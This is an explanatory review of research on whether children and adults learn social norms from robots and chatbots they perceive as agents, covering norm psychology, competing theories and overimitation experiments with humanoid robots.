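# Does perceiving a machine as an agent change whether people learn norms from it?

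## What counts as learning a norm, and as seeing a machine as an agent

A norm is a shared rule about what people do or ought to do. People learn most norms from one another, but they now also hear a lot about how to behave from machines, such as robots that play with children, chatbots that answer questions about quarrels and manners, and tutoring programs that praise some habits and discourage others. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether people learn more from a machine when they perceive it as an agent, meaning roughly something that can think, choose and act on its own. "Learning a norm" and "perceiving an agent" can each mean several things, so two studies can seem to disagree when they have only measured different things.

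Suppose three six-year-olds are asked separately whether it is OK to tease another child. A small robot tells the first child that it is, a chatbot gives the second the same answer in the same words, and the third reads those words on a printed card. (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) asked children this question in the company of a talking doll in *My Doll Says It's OK*.) All three children then answer "OK". The child with the robot may only have been polite to it, and the child with the card may have taken it for part of the instructions. If hundreds of children did this and more of them went along with the robot than with the card, the reason might be that the robot seemed to have a mind, or just that something that moves and talks is harder to ignore.

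### Norms, and the step from "is" to "ought"

*The emergence of human prosociality*, a 2014 article on how young children come to care about others and about rules, identifies two features of norms. They have binding force, meaning that people ought to follow them, and they are general, meaning that they apply to everyone who takes part in the practice. These features distinguish norms from mere habits and preferences. For example, a child who thinks that nobody in the class ought to tease has a norm, not just a dislike of teasing.

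Social psychologists also distinguish what people do from what they approve of, and *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* applies this distinction to research on children. A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do ("everyone here teases"), while an injunctive norm is a belief about what people approve of or ought to do ("teasing is fine here"). Norms also differ in content. Moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, concern harm, fairness or rights. Conventional rules, such as leaving toys in the box at snack time, rest on local agreement, and another nursery could drop them without wronging anybody. A machine might plausibly have better information about local conventions than a new pupil does, but it is harder to see what information it could have that would make teasing acceptable.

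Children move from "people do this" to "people ought to do this" with very little prompting. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, found that three-year-olds inferred a rule from watching an adult whose words and manner did nothing to suggest one, and then enforced it on others who broke it. Children also enforce rules they have made up themselves, and Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) report that they start doing so earlier than researchers had thought. The beginnings of norm learning may appear in infancy. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds and saw a surprise response when a group shunned someone who had behaved like everyone else, or welcomed someone who had not. The response reflects an expectation about how groups react, which is less than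 holding a rule.

Older children infer norms from how a group behaves, even when the group is invented. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* summarises work in which children aged 4 to 13 heard about two made-up peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks, with different habits. The children held that a Hibble should behave like other Hibbles and that it was bad not to. This tendency weakened with age, and adults did not show it. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* extends the finding to mainland China.

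It is less clear whether adults outgrow the habit. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that they too confuse what is common with what is permitted, and cites a survey in 30 European countries in which the more common people thought a questionable act was, the more justifiable they rated it. The causation could easily run the other way, since someone who sees nothing wrong with dodging tax may assume that everybody does it, though the article says that not all of its evidence is correlational. Tworek and Cimpian offer a possible explanation for the confusion, based on five studies of 629 children and adults. People tend to explain a regularity by something inherent in it (we give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful), which can easily lead them to think that giving roses is good.

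So a robot that gets out a toy at snack time might teach a rule without stating one. But children may first need to see the action as intentional. In *The early development of the normative mind*, Paulus and Schmidt describe three-year-olds inferring the rules of games from hints as slight as an agent acting intentionally. A child who thinks the robot is just running a program, or malfunctioning, has no such hint. This is a conjecture about machines based on research on people, but it is one way that perceiving a machine as an agent could determine whether a child sees any norm to learn.

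### Going along, accepting, applying, keeping

Uptake here means any measured shift in a person's judgement, belief or behaviour towards what a machine said or did. It covers at least four outcomes.

The weakest form of norm learning is compliance, which means going along with a source in its presence without necessarily accepting what it says. Private acceptance means coming to believe it. The difference can be very large, as shown by experiments in the tradition of the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a participant judges the length of lines after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) describes one such experiment, in which people followed the group's error on 43% of the critical trials when they answered aloud and on 12.5% when they answered privately.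 People with no group around them erred 1% of the time.

Sowden and colleagues attribute the part that vanished mainly to normative influence (following others to be accepted or to avoid disapproval) and the part that remained to informational influence (following others because they are probably right). They criticize most measures of conformity for failing to separate the two. A study that records only what the six-year-old says while the robot is watching can't separate them either.

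Acceptance comes in degrees. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* draws on a distinction by the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described private acceptance as a general and enduring change. A private answer given a minute later cannot show that a change is either general or enduring. To test whether it is general, a researcher has to see whether the child applies the rule to a new case, such as mocking someone's drawing, or to other people, for instance by telling a classmate that teasing is allowed. To test whether it endures, the researcher has to test the child again some weeks later, without the robot.

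A learner can show a later one of these outcomes without showing all the earlier ones. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), children watched a slideshow about an unfamiliar neighbourhood whose residents behaved either well or badly. They worked out what people there did, guessed at behaviour they had not seen, and adjusted their own conduct only for that neighbourhood. Their personal views about how people ought to behave did not change. The children had generalised a descriptive norm and acted on it without accepting it as a rule of their own. The tendency to move from "is" to "ought" therefore does not appear in some settings.

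### Four things called agency

In psychology, perceived agency usually means the degree to which someone believes a machine can think, choose and act on its own. Attributed experience is the degree to which they believe it can feel. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States to rate 26 entities on both, using questions about planning and self-control for agency and about pain and pleasure for experience. Among the 14 AI systems, Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored highest on agency, with 39.42 points out of 100. Participants rated ChatGPT about the same as a rock on experience. A robotic puppy called Jennie scored lowest of the AI systems on agency, with 21.85, but highest on experience, with 16.87.

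Some researchers also use "perceived agency" for a different belief, that the source is human. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use it to mean the belief that a real person is operating a virtual character. They had 24 people interview four such characters, told them at the start of each interview whether a person or a program was in control, and in two of the four secretly switched the controller after the second of five questions. Participants rated characters that started under human control as more human, regardless of who or what controlled them by the end. They liked a character that switched from program to human control more than one that remained a program, but did not rate it as significantly more human. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest change in belief.

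Finally, a person can encounter a social cue from a machine without forming any particular belief about the machine. Social cues are signals that people normally get from other people, such as gaze, a greeting, a name or a friendly tone. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users ascribed beliefs and goals to systems they admitted had neither. Some of this is harmless role-play, as *Three frameworks for AI mentality* allows, but the paper suggests that a significant number of users mean it. A transcript of someone thanking a chatbot will not show whether that person was role-playing.

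The six-year-old might smile back at the robot's big eyes, think it worked out the answer itself, worry that it will be sad if she disagrees, or suspect that her teacher is talking through it. Each is a different reason for saying "OK", and a questionnaire about how "humanlike" the robot seemed would not distinguish them.

### From cue to perception to uptake

The usual hypothesis is that a cue changes how people perceive the machine, and that this perception changes how much they learn from it. Researchers call this mediation. Either step can fail. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that descriptions and behaviour altered how much mind people attributed to a robot in virtual settings but not in real-world ones, so a designer cannot assume that adding a cue will change perception.

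Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers randomly give each child either a plain robot or one with a face and a name. The face and name raise ratings of the robot's agency by *a* = 10 points on a 100-point scale. Among children who met the same robot, the share who say that teasing is OK is *b* = 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point of perceived agency. The indirect effect, the part that runs through perception, is *a* × *b* = 10 × 0.5 = 5 percentage points. If the face and name raise the share of "OK" answers by 8 percentage points in total, the other 3 have some other explanation, perhaps that children pay more attention to a face.

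The 10 is a causal estimate because only the coin decided which robot a child met, but the 0.5 is not, because nobody assigned the children their perceptions. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that half of the children are eager to please. With the plain robot, the eager children rate its agency at 70 and 40% of them say "OK", while the others rate it at 40 and 25% say "OK". The face and name add 10 points to every child's agency rating and 8 percentage points to their chance of saying "OK". The two groups differ by 30 rating points and 15 percentage points, which gives a *b* of 0.5. In this example, eagerness produces both the higher ratings and the greater agreement, and perceived agency has no effect. An analyst who never measured eagerness would still report that 5 of the 8 percentage points came through perceived agency, when the true figure is zero.

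Measuring eagerness would fix this example, but other problems remain. The face may make the robot seem nicer, and niceness may raise both the ratings and the agreement. Or a child may agree with the robot first and then conclude that it must be clever. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* lists four assumptions behind this kind of analysis and points out that random assignment of the treatment ensures only two of them. The other two concern the link from perception to outcome, which is what matters here.

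Real studies often report a *b* of this sort. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population and let them change their answers after advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, and those who credited it with more feeling took it slightly less often. The researchers measured these perceptions rather than manipulating them, and the questions had factual answers. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general but did not follow its advice more, so a trust questionnaire is a poor stand-in for uptake.

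Researchers can get closer to a causal estimate of *b* by changing how people perceive a machine while keeping the machine the same. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed children aged 6 to 9 pictures of robots that differed only in colour. They described one robot as able to think, another as able to feel emotions and a third as having bodily feelings such as hunger. From about age seven and a half, children preferred the thinking robot to the emotional one as a source of names for new objects. They had no preference between those two when choosing whose example to follow in giving to children in need. However, the descriptions changed more than one belief at a time, since children also found the emotional robot nicer.

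### What would count as a yes or a no

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size. The most common is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average. If children who heard the robot rate teasing at 60 for acceptability on average, children who read the card rate it at 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the children who heard the robot would rate teasing above the card readers' average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Ladak and colleagues follow a common convention that calls 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

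Answering yes requires an experiment that gives every group the same message, randomly varies a feature intended to raise perceived agency, and checks that it did so. Uptake of the norm must also be greater with the machine that seemed more of an agent, at least in private answers. Greater uptake from a robot than from a printed card would not be enough. The evidence would be stronger if a different cue, which made the machine just as noticeable and likeable without making it seem more of an agent, did not increase uptake.

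A no is about as hard to establish as a yes. Perceived agency has to rise clearly while uptake stays the same, in a study large enough to detect a difference that matters. With two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5 takes about 64 people per group, and a *d* of 0.2 takes nearly 400. A null result from 15 children per group is weak evidence, and equal uptake doesn't answer the question if the cue never changed perceived agency. Even a clear no wouldn't mean that people learn nothing from machines, because the children with the robot, the chatbot and the card might all come to believe that teasing is fine.

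## Why perceived agency might matter, and why it might not

Psychologists and communication researchers have proposed several theories of how people learn from others and how they respond to machines. Perceived agency, the sense that a machine has a mind, plays a large role in some of these theories, a role only under certain conditions in others, and no role in a few. Few of the theories are about norms, so applying one to norms often means extending it beyond its original claims.

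### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues repeated experiments on how people treat one another, with a computer in place of one of the people. In one experiment, people rated a computer's performance higher when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass drew on 35 studies of social and other responses to media and concluded that people of every age and level of expertise automatically treat computers and television as they treat people.

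Reeves and Nass give an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people developed automatic responses to social behaviour and still have them. They retell a story about a US congressional hearing where the entertainer Shari Lewis had her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, make a statement about violence on television. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop.

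Reeves and Nass say that people respond socially to machines even when they think it unreasonable, and that they rarely mistake a machine for a human. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, describe people as applying social rules to computers "mindlessly". Designers might cite this theory in favour of humanlike machines, but it doesn't support the usual hypothesis that a cue works by changing how people perceive the machine. In this theory, the cue affects people directly, so a robot's friendly greeting should sway a six-year-old who knows that the robot is running a program about as much as one who thinks it is alive. It should sway their parents too.

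According to Reeves and Nass, people can deliberately override a social response, but this takes effort and is harder when they are tired or distracted. The theory therefore also predicts that cues will work better on distracted people. It would be hard to defend if cues increased uptake only among people who believed the machine had a mind, or if people learned more from identical behaviour when they thought a human was behind it.

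An early experiment came close to measuring uptake. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 undergraduates to rank 12 items by their importance for surviving in a desert. A computer then showed each student a different ranking and discussed the items. Its ranking always differed from the student's by the same amount, and it gave everyone the same information. Students who expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer moved their final rankings closer to the computer's than students who expected to be evaluated alone. The difference works out to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.9, a large effect. However, a shared evaluation also gives people a practical reason to take their partner's view seriously, and the experiment had no comparison group with a human partner.

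Other results suggest that it does matter whether people believe they are dealing with a person. In an experiment by Schechtman, people typed to a computer that gave scripted replies, and those who thought they were talking to someone in the next room did much more to establish a relationship. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a repeated game in which bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players learned they were playing with bots. In *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), adults gave in to a group of people but not to a group of small robots. None of these studies measured whether anyone accepted a norm, but they make it hard to argue that everyone responds to machines as they do to people.

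### The threshold model

The psychologist Jim Blascovich developed a threshold model of social influence for virtual reality, in which both cues and beliefs can matter. In the model, a virtual figure influences people once the interaction seems sufficiently like real communication. The belief that a person controls the figure and the realism of the figure's behaviour both contribute to this, and a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other.

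Suppose, using invented numbers, that believing a person is in control adds 60 points, realistic behaviour adds anywhere from 0 to 100, and people respond socially once the total reaches 70. A machine that people believe a person controls then needs only 10 points of realism, while one they think is a program needs 70. Between 10 and 70 points of realism, people respond socially only if they believe a person is in control. Above 70, they respond whatever they believe. If this is right, telling people that a teacher controls a stiff, unresponsive robot should greatly increase what they learn from it, while telling them the same about a fluent chatbot might change very little. The model would be wrong if belief mattered equally at every level of realism, or never mattered.

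von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010), in *It doesn't matter what you are!*, tested the model against the theory of Reeves and Nass. They had 83 adults answer personal questions from a virtual woman, such as what had been the biggest disappointment of their lives. Every participant met the same computer-run figure, but the researchers told half of them that it copied the movements of another participant. For half of each group the figure nodded as they spoke, and for the rest it just stared. People said almost twice as much to the nodding figure, 226 words on average against 119. Believing that a person was behind it made almost no difference, except that those who thought it was a program felt more of such emotions as fear and shame.

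Under the threshold model, the staring program should have had less effect than the other three versions, but the researchers found no such pattern. However, each version had only about 20 people, and some talked far more than others, so only a large difference would have shown up. How much people say about themselves is also very different from whether they adopt a rule.

Felnhofer, Knaust and Weiss pooled 20 virtual-reality studies with 911 participants. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. People who thought a human controlled the figure felt more strongly that someone was there (*g* = 0.65) and judged the figure more favourably (*g* = 0.30), but they behaved no differently towards it. Kyrlitsias likewise found that sensing the presence of a group of virtual people had no effect on conformity to the group.

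These results count less against the threshold model than they seem to, because the model applies mainly to deliberate responses. Automatic responses, such as keeping one's distance from a figure, may not depend on what people believe about the figure at all. A child who tells a classmate the next day that teasing is fine is acting deliberately, so belief might matter more there than for the behaviour in these studies. A later version of the model, in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing* (Blascovich and Beall, 2010), has four factors, one of which is theory of mind, roughly whether the user credits the figure with a mind. This version allows for people knowing that something is a machine but still believing that it thinks.

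### Natural pedagogy

A learner can seldom tell from a single event what holds in general. If an adult puts a toy in a box, a child could conclude that toys belong in boxes, that this adult likes tidying, or that this toy is now in this box. In their 2009 article *Natural pedagogy*, Csibra and Gergely propose that human communication evolved partly to solve this problem. Adults signal that they are about to teach, and the child then expects to learn something that holds beyond the present case. *Meaning as mentalization* lists three such signals, which infants may recognize by four or five months: eye contact, the sing-song speech adults use with babies, and responding in turn to what the infant does.

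Csibra and Gergely support this with experiments with infants. In one, nine-month-olds saw a person either reach for an object or address them and point to it, and the object was then out of sight for five seconds. Infants who had seen the reaching noticed if the object had moved but not if another had replaced it, while those who had seen the pointing did the reverse. In another experiment, 18-month-olds saw someone express a liking for an object. If the person had addressed them, they expected other people to like it too. Otherwise, they treated the liking as that person's own taste. Expecting others to share a liking is very different from learning a rule against teasing, but norms also have to apply to everyone.

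Eye contact can affect whether infants copy an odd action. *Social cognition* describes a study in which infants quickly learned to turn on a light by touching it with their heads if the demonstrator had first made eye contact, but hardly any did so otherwise.

A robot that looks at a child, says her name and then puts the toys away should therefore teach her a rule about toys, while one that tidies up without addressing anyone should teach her only what that robot does. It is less clear whether the child has to perceive the robot as an agent. *Meaning as mentalization* describes the signals as rather like a code, which an infant can use without working out what anyone is thinking. In that case, a machine with eyes and good timing might be enough to teach the rule. But Csibra and Gergely also say that infants learn this way from benevolent communicators, and an older child could doubt that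 a robot is one.

Infants follow a robot's gaze but benefit less from it than from a person's. In the experiments in *Do the Eyes Have It?*, 12-month-olds looked where either a person or a robot was looking, but only the person's gaze led them to expect an object there and helped them process it. *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants* reports a similar difference among 32 infants and suggests that they ascribed agency more readily to the human. That would support a role for perceived agency, but a robot's face also differs from a person's in ways unrelated to agency, such as its familiarity and how clearly its eyes move.

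*The cultural evolution of teaching* raises a more basic objection to the theory. It argues that the evidence for an inborn readiness to be taught is unsound, partly because infants don't consistently prefer direct gaze to averted gaze. Gaze may also matter little once children understand words. In *Children's reliance on the non-verbal cues of a robot versus a human*, when a speaker's label conflicted with where the speaker was looking, children overwhelmingly followed the label, whether the speaker was a robot or a person. How humanlike they found the robot did not predict how much they followed its gaze.

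Natural pedagogy would fail to explain how children learn from machines if children drew equally general lessons from a robot whether or not it addressed them. If they drew general lessons only from people, even when a robot addressed them just as clearly, being addressed would still matter but would not be enough.

### Norms that belong to a group

Many norms are agreements within a group, and perhaps only a member can show what the group has agreed. *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action* (Li, 2022) describes humans as jointly constructing a world of norms and conventions. In one of Li's experiments, three-and-a-half-year-olds set up a tea party with an adult or a six-year-old girl. Their partner recommended some items as a norm ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of plate") and others as a preference ("For my tea party today, I feel like using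 this cup"). Children followed their partner more when the partner stated a norm.

A robot can also say "we always", but children may not see it as part of the group. They could then believe what it tells them about volcanoes but ignore what it says about how to behave at snack time. An outsider can still teach a descriptive norm, as when a visitor who has watched the class all morning tells a new pupil that everyone puts the toys away first. But the visitor can't set an example of what "we" do, or object on the group's behalf when the pupil forgets. Moral rules should depend less on membership, since most people think that hitting is wrong in other groups too.

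On this account, belonging to the group matters more than having a mind. Children should learn the snack table's customs better from a simple robot that has sat there since September than from a much cleverer one that arrived today. The account would be wrong if children learned a convention as readily from a robot they clearly considered an outsider as from a classmate.

Nobody knows exactly what would make people treat a machine as a member of their group. In the desert experiment, Nass and colleagues told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer". This had no detectable effect on their rankings, while the shared evaluation did. The researchers argue that the study had enough statistical power, but with 28 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.75 standard deviations or larger. Also, what to carry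 in a desert is a question of fact, and an outsider may know the answer as well as a teammate does. Similarity could matter more than labels. Vollmer and colleagues cite an argument that people conform more to those who seem similar enough to compare themselves with.

### Judging the informant

People also learn from those who seem knowledgeable and well-meaning. If this is how they decide whom to learn from, perceived agency matters only as evidence of competence or good will. A child may assume that a robot that can think is more likely to have worked out the right answer, but stop considering whether it can think once she has seen how often it is right.

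Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new pupil thinks there is a 30% chance that children at her school take off their shoes at the door. A robot says that they do. If she thinks the robot is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is such a rule, her estimate should rise to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

If she thinks it is right only 60% of the time, her estimate should rise to 39%. The calculation does not include the robot's mind, so seeming to have one can affect her estimate only by changing how reliable she thinks the robot is. If two robots have the same known record, the one that seems more like an agent should not influence her more. A lasting difference in its favor would refute this account, at least if she also thought the two robots meant equally well.

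A pupil can't check whether teasing is wrong the way she can check whether shoes come off at the door. She may instead judge the source by whether it understands what being teased is like, in which case its perceived ability to feel could matter more than its perceived ability to think. Children may also trust a robot because adults have put it in charge. Yasseri and colleagues note that machine-generated outputs can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules, and in that case the pupil is trusting her school rather than the robot.

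Perceived agency can be a disadvantage when people judge a speaker's good will, because something that can want things can also have reasons to mislead. In the pupil's case, the speaker might be an older boy who thinks it would be funny to see her in her socks. If he says "yes" 80% of the time when there is such a rule and 60% of the time when there isn't, hearing "yes" should raise her estimate of the chance that the rule exists only from 30% to 36%. If she thinks a robot has nothing to gain by misleading her, she should believe it more than him, even if it knows no more about the school than he does.

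A machine may persuade people because it seems neutral and without motives. Seeming like an agent would then make it less persuasive, which is the opposite of the usual prediction. Researchers often call the rule of thumb that machines are objective the machine heuristic. This account would be wrong if people thought a machine was less biased than a person but learned no more from it, or if seeming to have wishes and opinions made it more persuasive. It also depends on people forgetting that a company built the machine and may have motives of its own.

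### Arguments, repetition and convenience

Finally, whether people adopt a norm from a machine may depend mostly on what the machine says, how often it says it and how easy the norm is to follow. A good reason not to tease someone is just as good when it is printed on a card. A claim tends to seem truer after people have heard it several times, and a writing program that suggests a polite phrase makes that phrase the easiest one to use. None of these effects requires people to think the machine has a mind. Content accounts like this one predict that changing the words will change adoption a lot, while changing the apparent speaker will change it little. They explain less when a robot simply tells a child that teasing is OK, because the child has no argument to weigh.

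The broadest evidence in their favour is *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. People attributed much less agency to the machines (*g* = −0.71) and thought them less competent (*g* = −0.46), yet they aligned with both kinds of partner to the same degree (*g* = 0.00, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.09). Because that interval is narrow, even a small average difference is unlikely. The result is also some evidence against the view that people follow whoever seems most competent, unless they respond to how well a partner actually performs rather than to how competent they rate it.

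However, "alignment" in that analysis includes not only taking advice but also moving in time with a partner and keeping a comfortable distance. The estimates of agency and alignment also come from different sets of studies. Zhou and colleagues also found that people showed less moral engagement with machines (*g* = −0.38), a measure that includes guilt. Someone who feels less guilty towards a machine may also care less about its disapproval. If so, machines could have less normative influence than humans even where people follow both equally on questions of fact.

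Content also can't explain everything, since the same information influenced some students in the desert experiment more than others. Explanations based on content would be clearly wrong if people learned more from the same words when they came from a machine that seemed more like an agent.

### What each theory predicts

The table shows how the theories predict uptake of norms would change if a machine seemed more like an agent but its words stayed the same. Several entries for moral rules are extrapolations, since most of the theories do not deal with morality directly.

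| Theory | Children | Adults | Facts | Conventions | Moral rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | Cues raise uptake; belief adds little | Same, especially when distracted | Cues help | Cues help | Cues help |
| Threshold model | Belief helps if behaviour is unrealistic | Same | Same pattern | Same pattern | Same pattern |
| Natural pedagogy | Being addressed helps; the role of belief is unclear | No clear prediction | General facts benefit | Benefit | Probably benefit |
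| Group norms | Little change unless the machine also seems to belong | Same | No change | Depends on membership | Depends less on membership |
| Judging informants | Helps until they know its record | Same | Helps if it suggests knowledge | Helps if it suggests local knowledge | Helps if it suggests understanding and good will |
| Neutral machine | Lowers uptake if they think about motives | Lowers uptake | Lowers it if the source could gain by misleading | Same | Same |
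| Content accounts | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |

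## Do children copy and believe robots as they do people?

Researchers who study how children learn from robots mostly borrow two tasks from research on how children learn from people. In one, a robot does something and the researchers watch what the child copies. In the other, two speakers disagree and the child decides which one to believe. The copying task is closer to norm learning, because children often copy steps that serve no purpose, as if those steps were part of how the task should be done.

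### Copying useless steps

Suppose a woman shows a five-year-old how to get a marble out of a transparent box. She slides a lever on the top back and forth, presses a button on the side, then opens a flap and pulls the marble out with a magnetic rod. The child can see that the lever and the button don't affect the marble, but will probably use them anyway when given a turn. Psychologists call this overimitation. Adults do it too, while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip the useless steps.

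*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) reviews competing explanations for why children copy unnecessary steps, such as using a lever that doesn't help open a box. Some psychologists think that children are confused about causes. People usually have a reason for what they do on purpose, so a child may assume that the lever helps, or copy everything now and work out later what she can leave out. Others think that children copy to get along with the person showing them, or because they take the steps to be a rule, like clinking glasses before drinking. In support of the rule explanation, Kenward found that preschoolers who overimitated also expected somebody else to perform the unnecessary steps. Copying a robot counts as learning a norm only if the rule explanation is right, since a child who copies because she thinks the lever opens the box has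 learned only a false belief about the box.

Schleihauf and Hoehl think both kinds of explanation are partly true. On their account, children copy quickly and without reflection when an action touches the box and looks as if it should do something. Once they know another way to get the marble, they start to consider whom they want to follow. To test this, the researchers had 61 children watch one experimenter tear up another's picture while a third comforted the victim. Either the unkind experimenter or the kind one then showed the child the long way to get a marble. Children copied both equally. The other experimenter then showed them the short way, and copying fell in both groups. Only children who had been shown the long way by the kind experimenter still used it more than children who had seen no demonstration.

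If children at first copy someone who tears up pictures as readily as someone who comforts the victim, they may also copy a robot as readily as a person without thinking the two are at all alike. Their behavior after they learn the short way is more informative.

The social motive may also depend on age and setting. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* describes research in which children who overimitated more tended to prefer children of their own gender and ethnicity, but this link appeared only by about age four and a half. *Watch me* (2026), a study of 160 German four- and five-year-olds, found that presenting the steps as how it "should be done" affected copying in the laboratory but not at home. Children may be more likely to infer a rule when a stranger shows them an unfamiliar box in a laboratory.

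### A robot and a woman with the same box

In *Preschoolers' Motivation to Over-Imitate Humans and Robots*, Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues (2020) showed videos of either an unfamiliar woman or Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, to 63 children aged five and six. Another 44 children saw no video. The woman or robot greeted the child, looked towards the camera and asked whether the child was watching. The experimenter turned her back during the video, told the child to get a marble however he or she liked, and left the room.

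Each child watched a video before each of three turns. The first and third videos showed the long way, and the second showed the short way. By the third turn, children had seen that they could get a marble without using the lever or the button. The table gives the average number of useless actions per child, out of a possible two.

| Who the children watched | First turn (long way) | Second turn (short way) | Third turn (long way) |
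|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1.45 | 0.52 | 1.48 |
| Robot | 1.53 | 0.65 | 1.62 |

Children who saw no video averaged 0.39. On the third turn, 20 of the 29 children who had watched the woman and 24 of the 34 who had watched the robot performed both useless actions. Some children took the marble out the short way, put it back and then went through the whole routine. This is hard to explain as confusion about how the box works. These children seem to have been following a rule, even if only "I do what you do".

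The sample was small but large enough to make a big human advantage unlikely. For the third turn, the published counts imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from children copying, on average, about 0.25 more useless actions from the woman to copying about 0.5 more from the robot.

However, the children may have been playing along with the experimenter, who had played a warm-up game with them and announced each video as the model's turn. If so, it would hardly matter who appeared on the screen. Schleihauf and colleagues can't rule this out, though they point out that other studies with a live experimenter and video demonstrations did find differences between conditions. The researchers also had the woman in the human video imitate the robot's clumsy movements so that the two videos would match. Her odd way of pushing a lever may have put some children off copying her, which would have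 hidden a real preference for people.

The experiment also doesn't show that children copied the robot because they saw it as an agent. When the experimenter asked whether the robot was alive, 33% of children said yes and 55% said no. But only 63% said that the woman was alive, so the question evidently confused many of them. So many children didn't answer that the researchers couldn't analyse the replies statistically. Some children waved back when the robot greeted them, which suggests that they responded to it socially, but not necessarily that they saw it as an agent, since children can wave at cartoons too.

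### Where children copied people more

Sommer, Davidson and colleagues (2020) did find a difference, which they state in their title, *Preschool children overimitate robots, but do so less than they overimitate humans*. According to AllPsych's *Children Will Imitate Robots*, children aged four to six watched a person or a robot open a box with a wooden stick after some pointless steps, such as tapping the top three times. The box held a toy for some children and was empty for others. Children copied pointless steps from both demonstrators, and the only noticeable difference was that they copied some of the robot's less often when the box was empty. Armitage, a co-author, describes testing close to 100 children at the Queensland Museum in what appears to be the same project. That would leave only about 25 children for each combination of demonstrator and box.

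Children also copied people more in two other studies. Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze (2024), in *Honest machines?*, a review of children's trust in technology, cite work by Fong and colleagues in which three- to six-year-olds copied an inefficient way of using a tool more from a human than from a robot. *Children over imitate adults and peers more than puppets* reports the result in its title from a study of 72 German children about the same age as those who watched Nao.

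The empty box could explain the difference, but two other results fit that explanation poorly. When there is a toy to win, a child may copy every step without thinking. When there isn't, about the only reason left to tap a box three times is that this is what one does, and a person's example may then count for more than a robot's. If so, robots would be least effective as models where copying looks most like learning a norm. But on the third turn of the marble experiment, children knew that the lever was useless and copied the robot anyway. And the children in the puppet experiment copied people more even though they were retrieving stickers.

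Children may have copied Nao so much because it greeted them and seemed to look at them, and researchers at Heidelberg set out to test this. In *Investigating the impact of social and biological cues in children’s perception*, Solyst and Pauen (2020) compared Nao's original behaviour with two altered versions. One had no greeting, eyes or friendly voice, and the other lacked these and also moved less smoothly. In *Investigating the impact of social cues in preschoolers' overimitation of humanoid robots*, Vogel and Fuß predicted that children would copy less without the social cues. Neither abstract gives the outcome. The results would help show whether the cues affect copying, because the robot performed the same steps with and without them.

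Evidence on whether young children read intention in a robot's gaze is mixed. In an experiment by Itakura and colleagues, two-year-olds who saw a robot try and fail to do something completed the action only if the robot had made eye contact. When the robot succeeded, they copied it with or without eye contact. The gaze may have helped them work out what the robot was trying to do, rather than decide whether it was worth following. Neuroscience News' *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots* reports a study in which a humanoid robot's gaze did not convey intention to young children the way a person's did.

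A third possibility is that children respond to whether the model acts by itself. In an earlier study by McGuigan and Robertson, children also copied a human more than a puppet, but they could see the person working the puppet. Nao seemed to move unaided. This explanation would give perceived agency the largest role, but it doesn't account for the gaps found between humans and robots. Children may also have copied the puppet less because it was obviously a toy.

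The groups were small, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Preschoolers clearly copy pointless actions from robots, probably about as much as from people or somewhat less. None of these studies shows that children copied more because they saw more of a mind in the robot.

### Who was right last time

Children also believe some sources over others, a tendency psychologists call selective trust. In the standard test, two speakers name familiar objects, and one gets the names wrong. The speakers then give different names for an object the child has never seen, and the child says what it is called. Psychologists usually treat this as factual learning. Names are conventions, since people could agree to call a cup something else, but the child doesn't have to say what people ought to call the object.

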